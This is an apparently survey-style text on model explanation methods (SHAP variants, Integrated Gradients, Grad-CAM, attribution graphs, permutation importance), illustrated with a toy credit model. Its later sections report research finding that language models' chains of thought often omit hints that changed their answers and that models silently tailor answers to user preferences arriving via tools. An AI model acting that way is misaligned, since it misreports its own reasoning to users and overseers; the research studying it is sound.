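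Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with the conditional rule using a model that returns the first of two features, in data where the two always match. The rule gives half the credit to the second feature, which the model ignores. They conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition wrong. On this view, researchers who estimate the conditional rule more accurately are making SHAP worse.

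Sundararajan and Najmi also found practical problems with the conditional rule. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only 3 of the 10 features, but the rule credited the other 7 too. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, every feature received an equal share, because no two patients then had exactly the same value for any feature. Knowing any one value identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and each feature comes first equally often. Counting similar values as equal avoids this problem, but the results then depend on how similar the values must be.

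A different weakness of the marginal rule is that it runs the model on off-data inputs. Four of the eight sets in the table above contain the missed payment or the late fee but not both. For those sets, half of the filled-in applicants have one without the other. As with LIME, a trained model's scores for such cases may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves well on the artificial cases that SHAP uses.

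A second credit model, 10 + 20A + 10C + 30AC, uses the late fee instead of the missed payment and gives every applicant in the lender's records the same score as the original. The conditional rule gives both models the same attributions, while the marginal rule assigns the 16.25 points to the missed payment in the original model and to the fee in the second. For someone studying the lender's records, which of the two inputs the model uses is an accident of training. It matters to the applicant, because getting the bank to cancel the fee would leave the score at 70 under the original model but cut it to 30 under the second.

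Kumar and colleagues found another problem with the conditional rule. Its results depend on which features the analyst lists. Without the late fee on the list, the applicant's contributions are 21.25 for card use and 16.25 for the missed payment. Adding the fee lowers the missed payment's contribution to 7.5, and the missed payment and fee together get only 15, although the model has not changed. If the missed payment were instead a protected characteristic and the fee a close stand-in for it, an auditor could more than halve the characteristic's apparent weight by adding the stand-in to the list.

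Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they see a use for this behaviour. A lender may leave a sensitive feature out of a model that still relies on it through correlated features. The conditional rule can give the missing feature credit, which exposes the problem, although they acknowledge that simpler checks of correlation can do so too. They also repeated their gene experiment with a training method that spreads weight across correlated genes instead of picking a few. The marginal rule then spread the credit as well, because the model's weight was spread across those genes. Some of the conditional rule's advantage in scientific work therefore comes from compensating for how a particular model was fitted, and a researcher can get the same benefit by choosing a different model.

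*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a compromise in which v(S) is the average score that would result if someone intervened in the real world to set the known features to the applicant's values. If missed payments cause late fees, the fee's contribution is 0, as under the marginal rule. If late fees caused missed payments, it would be 7.5. Another proposal, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, keeps the conditional rule but counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If missed payments cause late fees, the contributions are then 22.5, 15 and 0. Both proposals require causal knowledge that the lender's records cannot provide, and Kumar and colleagues regard the results' sensitivity to that knowledge as a serious limitation.

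*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. For explaining a refusal, though, the case for the marginal or single-reference rule is stronger, because disputing the late fee would not change the applicant's score. Chen and colleagues also consider being true to the model the best choice for most explanations. An analyst who uses the marginal rule should still check how the model behaves on the impossible cases, since they affect every number in the result.

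### Irrelevant features with high scores

Another criticism applies even when features are independent and the marginal and conditional rules agree. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use logic to find the minimal sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise. For the refused applicant, the only such set consists of card use and the missed payment, so the late fee is irrelevant.

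Their main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. When all four are 0, the tree returns 0. The values of features 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee this output, and no smaller set does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has the highest Shapley value of the four, because it affects the output for some other inputs. For instance, if feature 4 were 1, switching feature 1 would change the result. The Shapley value averages over such cases, even though they cannot arise while features 2, 3 and 4 stay at 0.

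A made-up loan model with two features shows how extreme this can get. Applicants with a guarantor score 30. Those without one score 35 if they have missed a payment and 15 if they haven't. Half of the applicants have a guarantor, half have missed a payment, and the two are independent. An applicant with both a guarantor and a missed payment scores 30. The average score over all applicants is 27.5. It rises to 30 if we know only that the applicant has a guarantor, and to 32.5 if we know only about the missed payment.

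The guarantor adds 2.5 points when it is added first and subtracts 2.5 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The missed payment adds 5 points when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so its value is 2.5. All the credit therefore goes to the missed payment, which makes no difference to this person's score, and none goes to the guarantor, which determines it.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares the scores on several datasets and finds real cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs, where a set of features only has to keep the output similar.

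A defender of SHAP can reply that its values correctly measure how an estimate changes as inputs become known. In the guarantor example, someone who knows only about the missed payment should raise the estimate from 27.5 to 32.5, and the Shapley value averages changes of that kind. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not help a lender that uses SHAP to tell people what their decision depended on, which is what many readers think the values show.

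Several papers try to repair the scores instead. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) keep the averaging but change how each set of features is valued. In the simplest version, a set is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The guarantor then gets 1 and the missed payment gets 0. For the refused applicant, card use and the missed payment get one half each and the late fee gets 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about database queries, notes the doubts about SHAP and suggests related measures.

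These scores fit the ordinary meaning of "the decision depended on" better than SHAP does. But they are harder to compute, because that requires proving that a set guarantees the output for every possible input. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge this drawback of the logical approach. The dispute over off-data inputs also applies to these scores. If we count only applicants who could exist, card use and the late fee together also guarantee a refusal, since everyone with a fee has missed a payment. The fee then becomes relevant, although the model never uses it.

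### KernelSHAP and sampling error

An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so most software works from a sample. The simplest approach is to draw arrival orders at random and average the results. With the all-zero reference, card use adds either 20 or 50 points to the applicant's score, depending on the order, so a single order misses the true value of 35 by 15. The average of 100 random orders typically misses it by about 1.5, and the average of 400 by about 0.75, because halving the error takes four times as many orders.

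KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression instead. It works like LIME but replaces the weights based on distance. A combination with k of the n features present gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ (number of combinations with k features present) × k × (n − k) ]

The weights are largest for combinations with almost every feature present or almost every feature absent. They are infinite when every feature is present or none is, which forces the formula to match the applicant's prediction and the starting value exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all the combinations gives exactly the Shapley values. They also report that, when using only a sample of combinations, KernelSHAP needs fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders does to reach similar accuracy.

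For the applicant and the all-zero reference, the fitted formula is 10 + 35A + 25B. It matches the model exactly on both, but it is 15 points too high on four of the six combinations in between. SHAP values can therefore be computed exactly and still come from a surrogate that describes the model poorly. The reader sees the coefficients but not these errors.

When SHAP values are estimated from a sample of combinations, repeated runs give different values, as they do with LIME. Checking the total doesn't reveal this variation, because KernelSHAP forces the values to add up correctly however small the sample is. An analyst has to repeat the run with different random seeds and report how much the values vary.

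The spread across repeated KernelSHAP runs covers only one source of error. For each combination of inputs, KernelSHAP runs the model on every background row, so 2,000 combinations and 100 rows require 200,000 predictions for one applicant. Analysts are therefore tempted to use a small background sample, but a different sample would shift the results again, and repeated runs on the same rows will not show that shift.

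Estimating the conditional rule is harder still, because every set of features needs its own average over similar people. One solution is to train a separate model for each set to predict the original model's score from those features alone. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, replaced this training with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables, which can make predictions from a new table without further training.

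Olsen and Christensen compared methods on five real datasets by the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated v, averaged over the sets. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimate would not score zero. On seven very strongly correlated measurements of shellfish, assuming independence scored 8.68 and TabPFN scored about 1.14. On a version with one more feature, TabPFN's error was 3.3% lower than that of the best earlier method, and it took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, though it ran on faster hardware.

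TabPFN did less well on models with abrupt jumps. For a random forest that predicted wine quality, its best score was 0.129, only slightly better than the independence shortcut's 0.145, while a method based on random forests scored 0.071. The number of sets also remains a problem. With 14 features there are 16,384 sets, and the more accurate settings took nearly three days to explain the predictions for 162 people. These results make the conditional rule more practical, but they don't show whether an analyst should prefer it, because the test assumes that the conditional average is the right target.

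### TreeSHAP's two modes

Lenders often use models made of many decision trees. TreeSHAP is a faster method for these models that follows the branches of each tree instead of sampling sets of features. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, rather than doubling with each feature. Sarpong and Commey describe two modes of TreeSHAP, which can give different results when features are correlated.

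The interventional mode applies the marginal rule with a background dataset. The path-dependent mode needs no such dataset because, when it reaches a question about an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presented this as a way to use the conditional dependence between features. But a tree holds information only about the features it uses, so this mode never gives the late fee the credit that the true conditional rule does. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked what the mode assumes, Lundberg replied that it uses the distribution "generated by the tree".

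A variation on the credit model shows what this can mean. Suppose that card use and missed payments go together, so that 80% of the people with either problem also have the other, and half of all applicants still have each. The average score rises to 37. A tree can compute the credit formula by asking about card use first or about the missed payment first, and every applicant gets the same score either way. With the late fee off the list, the applicant's contributions are:

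| Calculation | Card use (A) | Missed payment (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, card use asked first | 25 | 8 |
| Path-dependent, missed payment asked first | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| Marginal (interventional mode) | 19 | 14 |
| Conditional | 17.5 | 15.5 |

The path-dependent mode reverses the ranking when the two questions swap places, even though the function stays the same, because it adjusts the second question's branches for the answer to the first but not the reverse. In an ensemble of hundreds of trees, these effects may partly cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed. Janzing and colleagues report that the developers of the SHAP software later changed its tree explainer in line with the argument for the marginal rule. Readers still can't tell which mode produced the numbers if a report states only "we used TreeSHAP".

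### The choice of background data

The marginal rule's result is the average of the single-reference results for everyone in the background data. For the original credit model, the four kinds of applicant give:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Card use (A) | Missed payment (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| High card use only | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Missed payment and late fee | 20 | 50 | 0 |
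| All three | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 32.5 | 21.25 | 16.25 |

Each row compares the applicant with a different person. If that person also has high card use, the two do not differ on that input, so its attribution in that row is zero.

A lender that compares the applicant only with people it accepted would average the first three rows and report 28.3 for card use and 21.7 for the missed payment. If everyone in the background has high card use, card use gets 0 and the missed payment gets 20. If everyone has missed a payment, card use gets 25 and the missed payment gets 0. The choice of background can therefore remove either reason from the explanation. A lender could do this deliberately, or an analyst could do it accidentally by taking the background from one branch or one product.

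Sundararajan and Najmi regard the choice of reference as useful flexibility. They suggest picking one that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change. The third row does this if the missed payment can no longer be fixed, and it gives card use the full 50 points. This is good advice when the explanation is meant to help someone act, but it would hide the role of age or sex, as would a counterfactual search limited to changes people can make.

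The population average is a common choice, but it makes an odd comparison. As Kumar and colleagues observe, there may be no case with the average score. The lender's applicants score 10, 20, 30 or 70, and none of them scores the average of 32.5. The marginal values explain why the applicant's score differs from this average, but the applicant probably wants to know why it was above 40.

### What a SHAP value leaves out

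A SHAP value is not the effect of changing a feature. Low card use would reduce the applicant's score from 70 to 20. The marginal rule gives card use only 21.25 points, so an applicant who subtracted them from 70 would expect a score of 48.75 and another refusal. Removing the missed payment would reduce the score to 30, but subtracting its SHAP value gives 53.75. Made separately, the two changes would lower the score by 50 and 40 points. These effects cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 90, more than any score the model produces.

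The sign of a SHAP value can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around 0 and the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a SHAP value of +2. This output is the maximum, so any change to x would lower it, but someone hoping for a higher output might take the positive SHAP value to mean that a larger x would help.

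Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if a person's value for one feature is far more unusual than their values for the others. The expected output stays at its average until all the features are known, so the last feature added gets credit for the whole difference, and each feature is last equally often. Ranking features by the average size of these values over a dataset loses the same information.

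A SHAP value also doesn't show that a feature causes the real outcome. The marginal rule assigns 16.25 points to the missed payment because the formula uses it, regardless of what makes people default.

Everyday wording makes these mistakes easy to make. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a sample SHAP-based explanation for insurance customers that attributes a premium to driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). A customer could reasonably read this as a promise that a better driving record would cut the premium by up to 40%. In the same style, the lender would tell the applicant that card use had a 57% impact and the missed payment 43%. The applicant would not learn that fixing either one would have been enough.

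## Explaining neural networks: gradients, heat maps and written reasons

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered inputs. This takes a lot of computation for a neural network that classifies photographs, because even a small 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. An analyst with access to the network's internals can use calculus instead. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, which a credit formula cannot do.

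### Gradients and flat regions

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature. A slope is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the fast method of calculating slopes used to train neural networks, gives the slope for every pixel in an image in one run. A saliency map shows these slopes as a picture, with the steepest slopes brightest.

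If the features of the credit model could take any value between 0 and 1, the slopes for the refused applicant would be 20 + 30B = 50 for card use, 10 + 30A = 40 for the missed payment and 0 for the late fee. LIME's weights approach these slopes as its kernel narrows, since both then describe the model's behavior right next to the applicant.

A slope can miss a feature that matters. Suppose a lender adds up two warning signs, each between 0 and 1, and caps the total at 1:

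f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

An applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 scores 1. The signs add up to 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either has no effect and both slopes are 0. Even removing one sign leaves the score at 1. But an applicant with neither sign scores 0, so the two signs together account for the entire score. The slopes correctly describe the effect of small changes, but anyone who reads them as measures of importance will wrongly conclude that neither sign mattered. Neural networks can have flat regions like this, for example when a predicted probability is already so close to 1 that more evidence barely changes it.

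### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) proposed two axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that most earlier methods fail. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the model scores them differently, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this for min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a reference of 0, because the gradient is zero there even though the output differs from the reference output. Implementation invariance requires that two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions. TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode fails this axiom because it gave different results for two trees that computed the same function.

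Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts at a reference r, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the points r + t(x − r), for t from 0 to 1

For the capped score with (0, 0) as the reference, the line passes through the points (t, t). Both slopes are 1 until t reaches 0.5, where the total hits the cap, and 0 after that. Each slope therefore averages 0.5, and each feature gets an attribution of 0.5.

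The attributions add up to 1, the applicant's score minus the reference's, as completeness requires. The total equals this difference for any model smooth enough for the average to be defined. Software approximates the average from a limited number of points on the line, so if the total is off, the software needs more points. KernelSHAP's total can't be used as a check in this way because the method forces it to match.

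For the refused applicant and the all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients gives 35 for card use, 25 for the missed payment and 0 for the late fee. These values equal the single-reference SHAP values and also do not show the interaction. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not explain interactions between features or the logic of the network.

The result depends on the reference. If the capped score's reference is an applicant at (1, 0), who already scores 1, there is no difference in score to divide, so both features get 0. For images, a common reference is a black picture. For every black pixel in the photograph, xᵢ − rᵢ is then 0 and so is the attribution, which means the darkest parts of a black cat can never appear in the explanation. Sarpong and Commey list a blurred copy of the image as an alternative. Blurring keeps most of the colours, so the attributions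 mainly concern the detail it removes.

The attributions also depend on the path from the reference to the input. If the analyst raises x₁ from 0 to 1 and then raises x₂, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The opposite order reverses the result, although both paths satisfy completeness. Averaging over all paths that change one feature at a time gives the single-reference Shapley values, which can differ from the values that Integrated Gradients computes along the straight line. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0), x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. Integrated Gradients credits only the feature that limits the score, while the Shapley values split the credit equally because setting either feature to 0 would reduce the score to 0.

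The straight line is a natural choice because it treats features alike, but the original argument that it is the only suitable path had a gap. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later researchers found counterexamples, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. As with SHAP, an analyst still has to decide whether the axioms suit the question.

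### Heat maps

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes heat maps for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. The layers of these networks produce stacks of small grids, each recording how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last of these layers, calculates the slope of the class score with respect to each cell's value, and weights each grid by its average slope. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero, which removes regions that count against the class. In the original experiments, the map had only 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to about 16 by 16 pixels, and software enlarged it to fit the photograph. The maps are coarse but specific to a class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covered the cat and the "dog" map covered the dog, while two older methods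 with much finer detail highlighted nearly the same pixels for both classes.

A heat map shows where in the image the score is sensitive, but not which concept the network used there or how. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that their own Grad-CAM map located the cat but left it unclear why the network had chosen "tiger cat". When they combined Grad-CAM with a finer method, the result highlighted the stripes. But a bright patch on a striped flank could come from a network that detects stripes, fur colour or the outline of the body, and each of those networks would fail on different photographs. The viewer supplies the concept, usually the one a person would have used. Deletion tests can check whether the bright regions affect the score, and randomising the weights can check whether the map depends on what the network learned, but neither identifies the concept the network used.

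### Why token attributions explain little of a long answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each new token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Each choice is a prediction, so an analyst can use gradients or feature removal to find which earlier tokens influenced it. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, scoring the influence of every earlier token on each choice produces more than 600,000 numbers.

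The usual way to shorten the list loses its most useful part, the influence of earlier generated tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) reports that standard methods discard this influence and add up only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token. Suppose a language model gets the lender's rules and the applicant's file, writes "the risk is 70", and then writes "refuse". If 80% of the influence on "refuse" comes from the "70" and 20% from the limit of 40 in the prompt, the standard method would show the limit as the only reason for the refusal. It would leave out card use and the missed payment because they acted through the "70".

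Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, traces influence back through the generated tokens. If the "70" depended equally on card use and the missed payment, its 80% would be split evenly between them, so the explanation of "refuse" would be 40% card use, 40% missed payment and 20% limit. In tests on four small open models, CAGE improved the average scores of existing attribution methods by up to 40%. It assumes that influence passes along in fixed proportions, and it sets negative influences to zero, so the explanation would omit a fact that made refusal less likely. Even a perfect version would show which words mattered but not whether the model added the two problems together, checked for the combination or recalled a similar case from training.

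### Written reasons and planted hints

Most users will read a language model's written reasons rather than an attribution. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, and this text serves as a local explanation in plain language. But nothing in the model's design ensures that the text describes the computation that produced the answer. The model generates its reasons in the same way as any other text, so it can write a false reason as fluently as a true one.

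Reasons written before an answer are more likely to be relevant than reasons written after it, because the model can use them when it writes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers would change. The effect varied substantially between tasks, so a chain of thought may be essential to one answer and nearly irrelevant to another.

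Hint experiments test a model's written reasons more directly. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, using biases such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young, the biases changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

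In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length and detail are not good signs of faithfulness. Ordinary language models may do even worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often.

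Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted option after a hint in words, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was almost no guide to its rate, but the kind of hint made a large difference:

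| Content of the hint | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that relied on social pressure. This is worrying for a lender, because a manager's opinion or a previous decision in an applicant's file is a much more likely influence than a stolen answer key.

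The percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures acknowledgement. Young's alternative procedure, which first searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 98.9% and 68.3%. One likely reason is that a keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model explain the gap. These figures are therefore not fixed properties of the models. The tests can also wrongly count silence about the hint as an omission when a model switched answers for an unrelated reason.

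Users who see only the final answer, such as the applicant, learn even less about what influenced the decision. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are usually short, and a model might leave out the hint because it leaves out most of its reasoning.

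### Preferences that arrive through a tool

Language models increasingly work with email, documents and search results, so what influences an answer may not be in the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's views and asked about disputed matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The information was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

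Gema and colleagues counted a chain of thought as faithful only if it recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap remained when the researchers compared cues that models had rated about equally clear, so difficulty in reading the raw material does not seem to fully explain it.

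A low rate of disclosure matters little if a model rarely follows the preference, so they also calculated

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × share of those with no recorded decision

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, unrecorded tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Unrecorded tailoring was higher for tool results than for messages in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Some answers counted this way may match the preference by coincidence, with no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they could not eliminate it.

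Telling models to attribute all relevant information to its source did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring increased for messages. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 at detecting tailored answers from eight of the models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer helped little, improving its score by at most 0.019.

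Some of the missing information is present inside the network. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes how Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal values. Probes run before the model had written any reasoning matched a language model that read the whole chain of thought at predicting whether the model would use a hint. This is a good reason to look for explanations in the computation itself, though it does not prove that the decision was already final, since a probe can predict a decision accurately without detecting its cause.

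### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that lead from a prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They judged the network's own neurons too hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated concepts, so they trained a replacement for part of the network. The replacement imitates the output of the original neurons but uses many more units, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers call these units features, although they are not inputs. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or state capitals. Arrows in the graph show how much each active unit contributes to the next, and software removes the parts that contribute least so that people can read the graph.

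*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then tested the path through Texas in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas units with California units made it answer "Sacramento". A heat map over the words could have shown that "Dallas" mattered, but not that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

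The replacement is a surrogate, and its errors can be large. In a test on a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction for each prompt, equal to the replacement's error, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it. An exact match therefore does not show whether the two networks work in the same way.

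The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other units but are unexplained. For the small model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through readable units, and the rest began at error nodes. The traceable share can be far lower for unusual inputs. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

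Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information the model moved but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose B because a unit marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The hint experiments also use multiple-choice questions, so attribution graphs may be least informative in the cases where researchers have the best evidence that a model's written reasons are unfaithful.

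Changing a unit in the original network is the best check on a graph. Across many pairs of units, the influence the graph predicted correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect on the second unit of switching off the first. This is strong enough to make graphs a useful source of hypotheses, but not strong enough to justify accepting a graph without testing it. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from those successes.

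Later work reduces some of the error. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the network's own neurons and leaves the calculation of the output intact, so it does not need a trained replacement. It still approximates the interactions between neurons as linear. A more basic limit is access to the model's internal values. Anthropic has released tools for tracing small open models, but a lender that rents a closed model cannot inspect these values.

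Each graph also covers only one output token, while a chain of thought may contain thousands. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens, combines the results into a small graph for each sentence, and uses these graphs to look for written reasoning that does not match the computation. But it builds the graphs from a replacement network, so when a written reason does not match a graph, the error may be in the graph.

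## Explaining the whole model: importance rankings, effect curves and surrogates

A validator who reviews a credit model cannot read an explanation for every applicant. Global methods instead summarise the model's behaviour as a ranking of features, a few curves or a simpler model. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that most global scores are averages of scores for individual cases. An average can hide large differences between people, and several of these methods also run the model on inputs unlike those in the data to calculate the average.

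### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's predictions become when one feature no longer carries information. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model. The analyst records the model's error on a table of cases with known outcomes, shuffles one column so that each case gets another case's value, and measures the error again.

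importance of feature j = error with column j shuffled − error on the original table

Suppose every outcome in the lender's data equals the credit model's score, so the original error is 0. Shuffling card use changes its value for about half of the applicants. Their scores move by 20 points if they have a clean payment record and by 50 if they have a missed payment, so the mean squared error rises by ½ × (20² + 50²)/2 = 725. Shuffling missed payments raises the error by ½ × (10² + 40²)/2 = 425, and shuffling late fees leaves it at 0.

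These numbers rank the features but are hard to use for anything else. They are in squared points, and they are not shares of a total, since they add up to 1,150 while the variance of the scores is only 518.75. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) warns that the method shows neither the direction nor the size of an effect. Card use would still get 725 if it lowered the score by 20 or 50 points instead of raising it.

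Permutation importance can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose a faulty model adds 20 points for every applicant with an odd reference number, and these numbers are unrelated to default or any other feature. Shuffling them changes half of the scores but leaves average accuracy the same, so the importance is 0. Some applicants would still be refused a loan because of their reference number. An analyst can detect this by measuring mean squared error against the model's original scores instead of the real outcomes, which gives an importance of 200. A validator therefore needs to know which comparison a report used.

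### Shuffled rows that match nobody

When the lender shuffles the missed-payment column, half of the rows end up with a missed payment but no late fee, or the reverse. Permutation importance therefore depends on off-data inputs, as LIME and marginal SHAP values do. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

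Hooker and Mentch measured how correlated features distort permutation importance, using simulated data in which they knew each feature's true weight. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, but features 1 and 2 were strongly correlated (0.9). On average over repeated simulations with 2,000 cases each, permutation importance ranked features 1 and 2 above the other three for both random forests and neural networks. It often ranked them above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct. A linear model gave correct rankings with or without the correlation.

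A simpler simulation, in which the outcome depended only on feature 1 and feature 2 was merely correlated with it, showed why. A decision tree divides the data into boxes and predicts the average outcome in each box. The data had no cases with high feature 1 and low feature 2, so any box that covered this corner took its average from cases elsewhere, some of which had low values of both. The forest's predictions in the corner therefore depended on feature 2, and shuffling put many rows there. Neural networks' predictions in the empty corners instead varied widely between training runs.

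A feature can even strongly affect a model's output on unrealistic inputs while making no difference to any real person's score. Suppose training produces the credit formula plus an extra term, 40(B − C). B and C are equal for all real applicants, so the term is always 0 and their scores don't change. But shuffling the late fee now gives it an importance of 800, higher than card use's. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) proves with a similar example that a feature unrelated to the outcome can have a positive importance. This also happened by accident in the paper's simulation, where a linear model with interaction terms learned 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome, and permutation importance counted both as relevant.

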